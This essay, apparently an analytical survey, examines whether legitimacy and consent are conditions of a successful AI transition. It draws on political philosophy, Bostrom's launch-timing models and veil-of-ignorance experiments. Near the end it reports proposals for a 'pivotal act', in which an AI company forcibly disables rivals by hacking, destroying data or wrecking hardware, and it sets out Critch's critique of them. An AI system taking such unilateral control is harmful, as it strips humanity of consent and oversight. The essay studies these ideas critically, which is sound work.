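# Legitimacy and consent as conditions of a successful AI transition

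## What legitimacy, consent and success mean

Power is politically legitimate when whoever holds it has a right to rule, which a gang that merely gets its way does not. Philosophers and social scientists developed this idea for states, and writers on artificial intelligence now apply it to the AI transition, the period in which AI comes to match and then exceed people at most consequential work, together with the political changes this brings. In *Preparing for the intelligence explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to speed up research could make a century of technological progress happen much faster, and that this would raise problems that safe AI systems would not solve by themselves, such as AI-enabled autocracies, races to grab resources in space and the moral standing of digital beings. Some person or body will decide how to handle these problems, which raises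 the questions of whether the transition can count as a success if most people never agreed to the way it went, and whether an arrangement they did not accept could last.

Suppose a company of a few hundred people builds a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, and the system does just what its builders intend. They use it well, and within ten years doctors can cure most cancers and every household on Earth draws a comfortable income from the new economy. The company also uses the system to stop anyone else from building a rival, because it believes, correctly, that a careless rival could kill everyone. The company decides what the system will do for people, and no outsider can change those decisions. It has broken no law, since no legislature has written one on the subject, but it has never asked anyone outside the company. What, if anything,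 has gone wrong?

The case is generous to the company in assuming that its system is safe. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* predicts that a small secretive group would most likely end up with systems that do not share its aims while believing that they do. The concentration of power is more plausible. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* concludes that nobody can yet rule out a very fast, sustained and concentrated burst of AI progress, which would leave the leading project far stronger than everyone else. The harder objection applies even if the company delivers both safety and prosperity. *Alignment is not enough*, an essay about a fictional company called Onus in sole control of such a system, objects that nobody elected Onus's shareholders to represent humanity, so the company's control should only be a transition to control by a more legitimate body.

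The company makes a claim to rule when it forbids things and enforces the prohibition. If it had only published its cures, hardly anyone would ask by what right it acted.

### The right to rule and the belief in it

Legitimacy has two senses. Normative legitimacy is having the right to rule or decide, whatever people believe. Perceived legitimacy is a widespread belief that someone has that right.

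The sociologist Max Weber made the second sense standard in social science. He defined a legitimate order as one whose members believe it is legitimate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), he traced this belief to tradition, faith in a leader or trust in the legality of the rules. The belief interested him because he thought it held an order together better than self-interest or habit.

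Weber's definition fails as an account of the right to rule. Simmons (1999), in *Justification and Legitimacy*, points out that calling a state legitimate ascribes a right to the state, whereas on Weber's definition it only describes how the state's subjects feel. The definition would also let a state increase its own legitimacy through indoctrination or mind control. This objection is especially strong here because the company owns what may be the most persuasive machine ever built, and could use it to become legitimate in Weber's sense.

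Beetham (1991), in *The Legitimation of Power*, criticised Weber from within social science. He argued that power is legitimate when "it can be justified in terms of their beliefs", where "their" refers to the people subject to that power, even if they have not themselves concluded that it is legitimate. His example was the British electoral system, which lost legitimacy in a society that believed in representation as its results drifted away from the votes cast, even before the public noticed. Beetham assessed legitimacy at three levels: power should follow established rules, the rules should be justifiable by beliefs that rulers and ruled share, and the ruled should have expressed consent through an act their society recognises, such as voting or swearing an oath.

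The company does badly on those tests even if a poll would find everyone content. It broke no rule, but no rule gave it its position. Most societies hold that power over everyone has to come from the people or some other recognised source, and a lead in engineering is not such a source. Billions of customers may have clicked to accept its terms of service, and Beetham counts contracts as acts of consent, even self-interested ones. But a contract for a service is hardly agreement to a veto over who else may build AI. Beetham's approach is limited because it takes a society's beliefs as given. A hierarchy that everyone accepts on false premises could pass all three tests and still have no right to rule.

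### Legality, authority and justification

People often confuse legitimacy with legality. Beetham treats legal validity as only one ingredient of legitimacy, because the law itself may be indefensible. Simmons goes further, arguing that a state's lawfulness shows that it is good in one respect, but not that it has the special relation to a particular person that would entitle it to command her. In the scenario, legality settles almost nothing because lawmakers had not yet addressed the situation.

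The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* distinguishes bare power, which works by threats and offers, from de facto authority, which keeps public order and secures obedience largely because many people think it has a right to give orders. Legitimate authority has some moral standing to give them, and that standing can be thin or thick. In a thin case, an army that occupies territory after a just war may have good moral reason to use force there, yet the inhabitants may owe it no obedience and may even be right to try to escape. In the thickest case, an authority has a right to rule that its subjects must respect, and they owe it their obedience. The company certainly has power, but people would dispute whether it has anything more than the occupying army's moral permission to use force.

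Knowing best would not by itself entitle the company, or its machine, to be in charge. Experts have authority in a different sense, because they give people reasons for belief, and a layperson may take or leave their advice. The philosopher David Estlund calls the step from knowing better to being in charge the "expert/boss fallacy", and *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) applies the point to superintelligence.

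The discussion below relies most on Simmons's distinction between justification and legitimacy. Justifying an institution means answering the objections to having it at all, by showing that it is morally acceptable and better than doing without. An institution is legitimate towards particular people when it has the exclusive right to impose binding duties on them, a right to their compliance, and a right to use force if they do not comply. Simmons compares a state with a business. A firm can be efficient, generous and useful, and a good thing to have in the world, without gaining any right to have you as a client. Similarly, someone who treats others well and does them favours they never asked for does not thereby gain a right to order them about. The right would have to come from some actual dealing between the two parties, in Simmons's view typically consent, so a state may be legitimate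 towards one resident and not towards her neighbour.

This describes the company quite accurately. If results can justify anything, they justify what the company built, but it does not follow that the company may give orders to eight billion people who never became its clients.

Immanuel Kant would have disagreed, because he held that nobody's rights are secure outside a civil order under law, and that everyone therefore has a duty to enter one. A person who stays outside wrongs the others merely by remaining a threat to them. If he is right, the need for an institution is enough to give it a claim on people who refuse to join. Simmons replies that one person who refuses poses little danger to people who are already secure, and that Kant never shows why the duty should attach to the particular state that claims you. The first objection looks weaker for AI than for states, since one reckless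 laboratory might endanger everyone. The second still holds, because the need for somebody to prevent disaster does not establish that it should be any particular company.

Simmons's position also allows for self-defence. People have a natural duty not to harm others, and no one needs a right to rule to stop someone who is about to breach it. The company could therefore block a reckless rival, much as anyone may stop a neighbour from setting fire to the street, but this would not entitle it to decide everything else.

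### Where a right to rule might come from

Philosophers have proposed four main grounds, and they give different verdicts on the company.

Consent is the oldest basis for legitimacy in modern thought. John Locke held that nobody can come under another's political power without agreeing to it. David Hume answered that almost every state began in violence, so this test condemns nearly every government in history. The result of the test depends largely on whether the theory requires actual consent, given by people who are informed and free to refuse, or hypothetical consent, which people would give under stated ideal conditions. The company does not have actual consent, but it might have hypothetical consent.

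Theories that base legitimacy on good results are more favourable to it. Jeremy Bentham judged laws by the happiness they produce. Joseph Raz proposed that an authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. John Rawls and Jeremy Waldron objected that the utilitarian version offers nothing to those who stand to lose, though in the scenario there may be no such people. Rost raises a worry about Raz's test that is harder to answer. The test assumes that subjects can assess the authority's record for themselves, which is doubtful when the gap in ability is very large.

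On the fair-procedure view, legitimacy depends on how people reach a decision. On the purest version, any outcome of a properly democratic process is legitimate, because there is no agreed standard for judging outcomes. Estlund noted that flipping a coin is fair too, and defenders such as Thomas Christiano answer that only democracy publicly treats people as equals. The company fails this test even if a vote would have approved everything it did. Philip Pettit makes a related demand that nobody have uncontrolled power to interfere with you, whether or not they use it, because he thinks you are not free otherwise. Rost concludes from this that even a perfectly benevolent superintelligent governor dominates people who cannot effectively contest what it does.

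Finally, public justification requires that power rest on reasons the people under it could accept. Rawls held that rulers must act under a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as reasonable people, can endorse. The endorsement can be hypothetical, so a company with a sufficiently fair charter might meet this standard. Rost doubts that a superintelligence could if citizens cannot follow its reasoning. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026), a critique of the AI company Anthropic, argues that neither transparency nor serious intellectual work amounts to democratic authorization. This criticism is sound if legitimacy comes from procedure, but someone who thinks it comes from good reasons would first need to judge what the charter says.

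There is no neutral way, then, to judge the company's legitimacy. Rawls thought that just institutions are always legitimate. Pettit disagrees. He holds that a state is just if its social order secures everyone's freedom, and legitimate if it imposes that order in an appropriate way, so a state can be just without being legitimate. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about the company's world and still disagree about whether the company has a right to run it.

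### Interim measures and settlements

The company did two different things when it blocked a dangerous rival and fixed the terms of life under superintelligence. An interim measure is a temporary, reversible step to reduce danger that leaves the long-run order open. A settlement is a lasting arrangement of who controls advanced AI, on what terms and for whose benefit. Bringing about either without the consent of those it binds is imposition, but an interim measure may not need credentials as strong as a settlement does. A bystander may pull a stranger out of traffic without asking, but that does not entitle him to decide where she goes next.

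*Idea* (MacAskill, 2026) proposes a plan that illustrates both an interim measure and a settlement. Once a panel of experts confirmed that AI had crossed a threshold set in advance, the United States would halt work on frontier AI, the most capable general systems of the day, for one month, and convene an international convention during the halt. The halt is an interim measure. A charter from the convention that permanently set who controls superintelligence and who shares in the proceeds would be a settlement.

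The longer an interim measure lasts, the harder it is to distinguish from a permanent one. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would postpone superintelligence until adequate safeguards exist, potentially for decades. The paper accepts that this would forgo beneficial uses of AI and open some routes to authoritarian abuse, though in its view fewer than the present course would. For a person of sixty, a thirty-year pause is close to permanent. Such a measure stays interim only if there is a real way to end it, preferably one that does not depend on the goodwill of whoever imposed it. *How to make the future better* recommends that new institutions governing superintelligence lapse unless somebody reauthorizes them, and cites Intelsat, the US-led satellite network, which began under "interim agreements".

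The statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, which has more than 133,000 signatures by Rost's count, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". It requires public agreement to lift the ban but not to start it. Signatories could defend this difference by saying that a ban leaves people where they are, while building superintelligence exposes everyone to a new danger. That is a fair reply about risk but a weaker one about benefits, since waiting has downsides too, and someone with an incurable disease might reasonably want a say in it.

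### Three ways legitimacy could be a condition of success

Calling legitimacy a condition of a successful transition may mean that it is part of success itself. *What Success Might Look Like* describes an economy full of superintelligences in which Alice still meaningfully controls her business and its AI. It treats that control, together with her society's control of its own destiny, as the fundamental condition of success. By that measure, the company's world lacks a component of success, however rich and healthy its people are. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on authority gives a reason for this view. Where rulers have only a justification for coercion, they administer people towards a good outcome, and people obey to avoid punishment. A right to rule that citizens recognise engages them as moral persons, and the entry calls the other kind of society "a pale shadow" by comparison.

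A person can believe this and still think the company did nothing impermissible. Self-government may be one good among several, and it may be permissible to sacrifice it when the alternative is extinction. She can think the company was right to act and expect the order to last for centuries, yet still consider the transition less successful than it could have been.

Legitimacy could instead be a moral limit on how anyone may pursue success. Rost mentions prominent researchers who regard building superintelligence without humanity's explicit consent as an impermissible imposition. Someone who holds only this view can define success as safety and prosperity, accept that the company fully achieved it, and still condemn the company. Similarly, a thief who builds an excellent hospital with stolen money has still wronged the money's owner. This view does not imply that the order will fall.

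Or legitimacy may help make success last. Beetham argues that rulers without it have to rely on force, which is expensive, and that their power can collapse very quickly once the force falters. He cites the communist governments of Eastern Europe in 1989, which were doomed once Mikhail Gorbachev made clear that Soviet troops would not rescue them. Automated decisions may face a similar problem. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that a decision without comprehensible reasons looks arbitrary even when it is correct, which erodes the beliefs on which acceptance rests. A person who cares about legitimacy solely because it helps success last would see no loss and no wrong if propaganda or automated policing kept the peace equally well. She also needs only perceived legitimacy, or something like Beetham's version of it, because the effect depends on what people believe and do, whereas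 the other two views concern the right itself.

So evidence against one view may not count against the others. Fifty calm years under the company would count against a prediction of revolt, but would not show that the company had a right to rule or that its subjects were missing nothing. Advanced AI may also weaken the causal link between consent and stability. The rulers Beetham studied needed soldiers, clerks and workers, who could refuse to cooperate. A company with machines for all of that work would need far fewer people's consent to stay in power, so an argument for seeking their consent that rests only on stability would become weaker as the machines improved.

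## What it would take for humanity to consent

The company in the scenario never asked for anyone's consent, and its machines might let it stay in power without consent. If it wanted to ask anyway, what would it have to ask people, and what answer would count as consent?

Doctors and scientists treat consent as valid when a person knows what she is agreeing to and what could go wrong, is free to say no, and agrees to something specific. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers at the AI laboratory DeepMind followed this practice in studies using an online game about harvesting trees. An ethics committee reviewed the plan, and every volunteer gave informed consent. The researchers had presented computer programs as human players, so they told the volunteers the truth at the end. A typical volunteer in the first study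 risked about eleven minutes of his time. Nobody has tried to obtain consent in this way for superintelligence, which would require asking everyone.

### Information, refusal and a definite object

To consent, people would need to know the risk, and nobody does. Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10%. Franzen is more afraid of people using AI to oppress and kill other people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom is so unsure of the risk that one model in his *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) gives equal weight to seven values between 1% and 99%.

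People can consent to something even when its outcome is uncertain. Patients can validly consent to trials of untested drugs if their doctors tell them what is and isn't known. An AI company could likewise publish its test results and its staff's honest estimates, but making sure that eight billion people understood them would be much harder. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence. Fred could not say how to program an AI, but he would certainly not want one that covered the solar system in paperclips. So people may know enough to answer a simple question about danger long before they could choose a design.

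Freedom to refuse is harder to provide. A patient can avoid an operation's risks by declining it, but a person who objects to superintelligence is still exposed to its effects if others build it, including the risk that it kills everyone.

It is also unclear what people would be consenting to. Yudkowsky is certain that something about the far future will horrify people alive now, however well things go, just as the America of 2000 would have horrified Americans of 1800. Agreeing to superintelligence therefore means agreeing to many things no one can describe. People do make open-ended commitments, such as marriages and constitutions, but they can usually end or amend them. A company could make its question more definite by asking about one step at a time. Bostrom distinguishes the period before a superintelligence is ready from any pause between then and its release, and someone could sensibly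 agree to building and testing a system while leaving her decision about its release for later.

### Silence, residence and subscriptions

Express consent is agreement that someone states or signs, and humanity has given none to the AI transition. John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people can also consent tacitly, through conduct. In his view, anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory, even by travelling freely on the highway, agrees to obey its laws for as long as they do so.

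David Hume replied in "Of the Original Contract" (1748) that staying in a country does not show consent if leaving is not a real choice. A poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages cannot simply emigrate. Hume compared him to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep. Remaining on board does not show that this man accepts the captain's authority, because he could leave only by jumping into the sea and drowning. The AI transition is a worse case than Hume's, because superintelligence would matter in every country, so even people with the means to emigrate could not avoid it by leaving.

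Silence can still be consent in the right setting. Simmons gives the example of a company chairman who announces a change to the meeting schedule and asks for objections. The board members who keep quiet have agreed, because they knew he was asking, had time to speak, and could have objected easily and without much harm to themselves.

The claim that people have already consented to the AI transition by using AI products has some merit. Users pay the companies, many of them know roughly what the companies are trying to build, and most subscribe by choice. Someone who knowingly funds a project year after year is in a weak position to complain that it went ahead.

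But no company has announced that it will treat a subscription as consent to superintelligence, so a customer who wants help with a cover letter does not know she is being asked. Some people use AI because their employer tells them to. The technology journalist Brian Merchant, quoted in Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, finds workers made miserable by their companies' AI policies more often than he finds workers replaced. Cancelling a subscription would also not make the customer any safer. And the argument does not apply to people who have never used the products, though they would face the same risk. At most, customers share responsibility for what their money pays for.

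### Risk without permission

Those who build superintelligence without people's consent are imposing a risk of death on them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, told AFP that governments were letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". He called this "a total dereliction of duty", as Fortune (2026) reported from a summit in New Delhi. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and had previously worked at OpenAI, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

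The philosopher Émile Torres makes the argument at length in Truthdig. Torres points out that the heads of AI companies themselves give high estimates of the danger, and attributes a figure of 25% to Anthropic's Dario Amodei and 20% to Elon Musk. Torres argues that if the head of McDonald's announced a 25% chance that everyone who ate its burgers over the next year would die, the authorities would shut the company down. Torres calls it tyranny that the AI companies continue their work "without the permission or consent of the people".

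The comparison understates the case against the AI companies, since a person can avoid burgers but not the risk from AI. It also does not depend on who is right about the odds. A man who fires a gun into a crowd believing that one chamber in four is loaded does wrong even if all of them are empty. A developer who sincerely thinks the risk is one in a million is in a different position, though people might ask why he should be the one to estimate it.

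Torres, however, moves quickly from each person's consent to the public's wishes, arguing that a vote would probably end the enterprise. Whether the public has given a mandate is a separate question from whether each person has consented, and it depends partly on polls. If 70% of humanity voted to build superintelligence, the other 30% would still face a risk they had refused.

### When everyone holds a veto

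Taken strictly, the argument from permission gives every person a veto. This would forbid nearly everything, because among 8.2 billion people somebody will always say no. Driving puts strangers at some risk without their permission, and so does flying over them. Any new factory, dam or vaccine programme would need the agreement of everyone it might conceivably hurt.

In 1972 the legal scholar George Fletcher proposed a reason why driving is permissible anyway, which is that people may impose risks on each other when the risks are roughly reciprocal. Drivers endanger each other about equally, and everyone gets to use the roads. On his view, someone who creates a much larger, one-sided risk owes compensation to those he harms. This seems to me about right as a description of ordinary practice, but the risk from superintelligence is not reciprocal. A herder in Mongolia exposes an AI laboratory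 to no danger comparable to the one it creates for him, and no court could order compensation after an extinction. So a person can reject the universal veto and still hold that imposing a risk this large and one-sided requires more authority than the developer's own judgement.

A veto can also harm people who never consented to it. A woman with motor neurone disease might die during a ban that one objector brought about, when a superintelligence could have cured her. Perhaps no one owed her a dangerous experiment, and failing to invent a cure does not normally wrong the people who would have used it. But an enforced ban does more than fail to help, because it stops willing scientists from working for willing patients. Building superintelligence and forbidding it both affect people who have refused, so requiring unanimity cannot settle the choice between them and favours whichever one people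 treat as the default.

### The case against waiting

Bostrom starts from the fact that about 170,000 people already die every day. He argues that developing superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal heart condition than like Russian roulette.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

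(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. The result concerns only the life expectancy of existing people and leaves out future generations. Bostrom adds that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy, and the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* opens with a note that an overall verdict would need other important factors.

A 5% risk is closer to what many people argue about. With 8.2 billion people alive, a 5% chance of killing everyone amounts to 410 million expected deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent nearly all of those deaths and waiting would remove the risk completely, waiting would save lives on balance as long as it took less than 410 ÷ 60 years, or just under seven. If waiting only halved the risk, the limit would be about three and a half years. If waiting removed the whole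 risk but superintelligence would have prevented only a third of deaths, the limit would be about twenty years.

Bostrom's fuller model lets the risk fall gradually as safety research advances. The risk starts at p₀ and declines at a continuous rate r, while people die at a yearly rate m₀ before the launch and m₁ after it. Life expectancy is highest if the launch comes at

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

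or immediately if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. Waiting is worthwhile as long as each extra month removes more risk than ordinary mortality adds. In most cases Bostrom gets delays of a few years at most, and he recommends moving quickly to a working system and then pausing briefly before its full release, when safety researchers could learn most from it.

One of Bostrom's inputs overstates how many people would die while waiting. He sets m₀ at 1/40, or 2.5% a year, to match the 40 years that people have left on average. But 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, which is only 0.7%, because most people alive are a long way from dying. The model therefore overstates deaths during a short delay by a factor of more than three. If the risk starts at 5% and safety work halves it every year, the optimal delay is about seven months with Bostrom's figure and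 nearly two and a half years with the real death rate.

Better inputs would improve the estimate but could not show that anyone had agreed, because the calculation gives the same result whether every adult on Earth said yes or no one was asked. It also gives very different acts the same score. Bostrom notes that x could stand for the expected share of humanity that dies in the launch, in which case a 5% chance of killing everyone scores the same as the certain death of 410 million people. Someone willing to take the first risk herself might still want to know who chose the people who would die in the second case.

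The total also doesn't show how differently the risk affects different people. By Bostrom's figures, a healthy woman in her early twenties has about a 0.07% chance of dying in a given year, so a 5% risk of dying equals roughly seventy years of risk at her current rate. For a man of ninety, whose chance of dying within the year is around 15%, it equals about four months. Bostrom accepts that their interests conflict. The old, the sick and the poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than people who are comfortable and secure, and he thinks that giving extra weight to the worst-off would make the best date earlier.

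In Bostrom's comparison of developing superintelligence to surgery, the patient decides for himself whether to have the operation. A surgeon who operated on him against his will would commit a crime, even if the operation gave him ten more years. But a superintelligence project would affect everyone at once, including people who would rather go without it.

A consent process that included the dying might lead to an earlier launch. Bostrom worries that if the people who control the launch are never very old or very sick, they may keep postponing it for reasons that suit them.

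### What people would agree to

If it is impossible to get actual consent from everyone, it may be enough that people would agree under the right conditions. Doctors rely on this when they operate on an unconscious patient. John Rawls built a theory of justice on a similar idea in 1971. He asked which principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing whether they would be rich or poor, talented or not, and argued that principles chosen this way would be fair.

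Ronald Dworkin objected in 1973 that a hypothetical contract is not a contract at all. Suppose I would have sold you a painting for $100 on Monday because I did not know its value. On Tuesday I learn it is a masterpiece. You cannot make me sell it to you for $100 on Wednesday just because I would have agreed on Monday. Likewise, even if people would have agreed to superintelligence under ideal conditions, they have not promised its builders anything.

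Cynthia Stark replied to this objection in 2000 that the purpose of hypothetical consent is to show that an institution is legitimate, meaning that it may enforce its rules, even if such consent can't create an obligation to obey them. If reasonable people would agree to the rules, that is evidence that the rules treat them acceptably. If she is right, hypothetical consent could at best give the company permission to act, but not a claim to people's obedience.

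Hypothetical consent is most convincing for people who cannot answer, such as unconscious patients. Humanity can be asked, and others are often bad at guessing what a person wants. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged eighty and over, most of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health. The surrogates who answered for them consistently expected them to be more willing to give up time than they were. Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician of 58, fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65 and finds Bostrom's accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. He has heard the argument for an early launch and rejected it, although a model might show that a man of his age would gain from one.

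### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should start from humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. To explain volition, he gives the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, which is really in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but in a clear sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his volition. He suggested that the superintelligence should act where people's extrapolated wishes agree and leave options open where they diverge.

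Agreement here depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are as well as how many people share them, so a weak, confused preference among 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear one among 10%. In Yudkowsky's first version, the machine would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, which gives objectors a partial veto. Even before he published the essay, he had second thoughts about building these rules into the starting design, because they might make it too hard to correct the programmers' mistakes.

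He also used the term "distance" for how far an extrapolation strays from real consent. At a short distance, Fred would readily agree once someone explained, and anyone can check this by telling him where the diamond is. At a long distance, the present Fred would find the wishes attributed to him incomprehensible, so nobody could check the machine's account by asking him. The claim that he consents would then rest entirely on trust in the machine.

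Yudkowsky saw the danger in people overriding each other's stated wishes in the name of what they would really want. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", and nobody should believe a politician who claims to carry out Fred's volition while Fred protests, because human beings predict too badly and are too fond of interfering with others for their own good. He thought that different precautions applied to a superintelligence. But people would write the extrapolation method and switch the machine on, acting on behalf of others who might be protesting. Yudkowsky conceded that handing decisions to humanity "is still a decision", and considered appointing a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no, which would leave one person consenting for everybody.

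A later and more modest account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, treats the method as far too difficult for a first superintelligence and suggests that people could agree on it in advance as a target for a later one. Two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron can still agree on an experiment to measure it. Similarly, people with rival moral views might agree to extrapolate everyone's wishes before any of them knows the result. This would be actual consent to a procedure, so it would avoid Dworkin's objection, but only for the people who took part. In Arbital's account, these would mainly be the members of an AI project and others who want to hold them to their word.

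"What humanity would agree to" has no fixed meaning until somebody chooses a procedure for combining people's wishes. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted Thomas Cederborg's objection to one such procedure, in which factions bargain and a random person becomes dictator if talks fail. Suppose that 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell would be a hundred times as bad as a heaven would be good. The others would then give that 1% almost anything to avoid the random draw. With a different fallback, the same people with the same wishes would agree to something else.

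### The veil of ignorance in the laboratory

Rawls's thought experiment is easier to try out. He expected people behind the veil of ignorance to protect the worst-off, while the economist John Harsanyi expected them to maximise total welfare. For superintelligence, Harsanyi's chooser would make a calculation like Bostrom's. It is less clear what Rawls's chooser would do, because the worst-off person might be a dying patient who gets no cure or a child killed by a failed launch.

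Weidinger and colleagues tested the veil on a much smaller question about AI. Across five studies, they recruited 2,508 people in Britain through an online platform and analysed the answers of 2,101. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees from fields of unequal density, with an AI assistant to help. Participants chose whether the assistant would help the worst-placed players or maximise the harvest by helping the best-placed. Half chose behind the veil, before learning which field was theirs, and the rest chose after learning it.

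In the first study, the odds that a participant chose to help the worst-off were 9.3 times as high behind the veil, with a wide margin of error (2.7 to 37.6). In the two largest studies, with about 890 people each, the odds were 2.6 and 2.2 times as high. The researchers then moved participants to new fields and asked whether they would make the same choice. In the second study, 66% of those who had chosen to help the worst-off from behind the veil kept that choice when it would now leave them worse off, compared with 30% of those who had made it knowing their position. Participants' mentions of fairness when explaining themselves predicted their choices much better than their attitudes to risk or their politics did.

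People may therefore accept terms chosen behind a veil even after they learn that they lose by them, which could help a settlement last. But the effect on choices disappeared in the fifth study, where the researchers replaced the descriptions of the two principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B". Choices also depend on which principles are offered. Decades earlier, Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer had 34 groups of five students choose among four principles for distributing income, and found support for maximising the average while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) repeats that experiment with AI agents in place of the students. The results may reveal something about the agents, but the agents' agreement does not count as any person's consent.

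The British volunteers chose how an assistant would share out its help. It could not harm them, and they had no option to refuse it.

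## Whether a good outcome can justify imposing a settlement

Nobody is going to collect eight billion signatures. A company or government that believes it can bring about a very good future may therefore stop asking for consent and appeal to results instead. Its argument for imposing a settlement needs five premises:

1. The settlement would be far better than anything that would happen otherwise.
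2. No route that people agreed to would get there in time.
3. The actor imposing it can know both of these things.
4. The actor will use its power as it promises.
5. Nobody's rights forbid it.

All five premises have to be true. Someone who gave each an 80% chance, and treated them as independent, should give the whole set only about a 33% chance (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). High stakes count both for and against acting on those odds. People rightly act on worse odds when enough lives depend on it, but if one of these premises is false, the result may be a permanent tyranny.

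### What the outcome has to beat

Some philosophers think legitimacy depends only on results. Richard Arneson has long argued that a vote is a small share of power over other people, and that nobody has a right to such power unless its use leads to good results. Matthias Brinkmann argues in *An Instrumentalist Theory of Political Legitimacy* (2024) that outcomes justify power more than its origin in consent or elections does. On such views, people should keep democracy while it works and replace it if something else would reliably protect them better. These views would readily justify imposing a settlement that prevented extinction and cured most diseases.

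If an opponent replies that self-government is itself part of success, the instrumentalist can count self-government as one of the goods at stake and point out that extinction would end it too.

Defenders of an imposed settlement have a harder problem in choosing what to compare it with. Almost any order is better than extinction, but an actor strong enough to impose a permanent order on everyone is probably also strong enough to stop the dangerous projects and leave everything else open. The settlement therefore has to be far better than a halt followed by people choosing for themselves. Defenders could answer that the halt would break down, which may be true in a given case. If they answer that people would choose badly, their argument rests on a low opinion of what everyone else wants rather than on the danger of AI.

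His forecast must also allow for how people will react. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026), Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues imagine AI booking systems that make phantom reservations to secure tables for their users. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and hundreds of people go hungry outside half-empty dining rooms, although every system has done its job perfectly. The harder one actor exploits past patterns, the faster others adapt and make those patterns useless. A planned settlement could go wrong in the same way if its designers accounted for everything except people's resistance to it.

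### Ending the danger alone

Treaties take years, and a careful laboratory might be only months ahead of a careless one. For this reason, some people in AI safety have concluded that one actor should end the danger alone through a "pivotal act", a single action large enough to move humanity from a dangerous path to a safer one. Yudkowsky's usual example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI. He uses it to show how much power such an act would take, not to propose it as a plan.

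The AI researcher Andrew Critch, in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), reports meeting at least a dozen people who seriously wanted an AI company to shut down all the others by force. His examples include threatening rivals, hacking them and destroying their data, and sending tiny robots to wreck their hardware. Critch accepts that unsafe AI could kill everyone, and that some project will probably build it if the world lets every project continue. He denies that the first company to build a safe system should therefore attack the rest.

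Critch thinks the harm would start years before any attack. The company would have to hire people who could live with a hostile attitude to the rest of the world, and such people would struggle to cooperate with outsiders. As the company grew, they would start to distrust each other and to suspect recruits who sounded like outsiders. Staff would leave and talk, so rival companies would learn that this one was willing to break into their property. Those rivals would fear for their own safety if the raid went wrong, and would race harder and take more risks. If the company did win, its staff would feel pressure to act before anyone could stop them.

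Critch also thinks the argument wrongly assumes that the company must do everything itself. Long before the company could overpower its rivals, it could show surprising capabilities to neutral and influential outsiders, who could then help regulate the technology. He agrees that humanity should develop ways to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, but he thinks AI developers should not be the ones planning to do it.

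Defenders of pivotal acts replied that governments have seen frightening demonstrations of gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous, and have not banned it, although plagues are easier to understand than AI and less money is at stake. They complained that Critch listed the drawbacks of acting alone without comparing them with the odds that governments would act together. One of them estimated that a lone actor was several orders of magnitude more likely to succeed. They also worried that extra steps would slow down a careful project while careless ones carried on.

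Critch's alternative is to have many institutions reach the same result together. For instance, some companies and states might design devices that shut down hardware running rogue AI, while others installed them on their own territory. The world would change piece by piece, and no single actor would seem about to take over. He doesn't promise that this will work, only that it is safer to try. Yudkowsky asked who would monitor every computer in such a scheme, and what violence a country would face if it refused. His question is fair, because an arrangement with many participants can still be imposed on those who stay out.

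If a company acting alone destroyed the world's AI chips, governments would treat it as an enemy and rebuild the factories. To stop them, the company would need to defeat their armies or win over their leaders, and then keep doing so. A pivotal act, meaning a unilateral action that ended the danger from AI, would probably turn whoever carried it out into a world government, even if they hadn't intended that.

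None of these predictions has been tested much. Critch noted with relief that the successful laboratories of 2022 did not share the pivotal-act philosophy, so no one had seen one adopt it. One critic, who had doubted that governments would act, later conceded in a comment on Critch's essay that they had moved slightly closer to stopping AI development, though he still expected no ban. No general argument can establish in advance whether an agreed route would come too late, because that depends on the date and the government.

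### When one mistaken actor is enough

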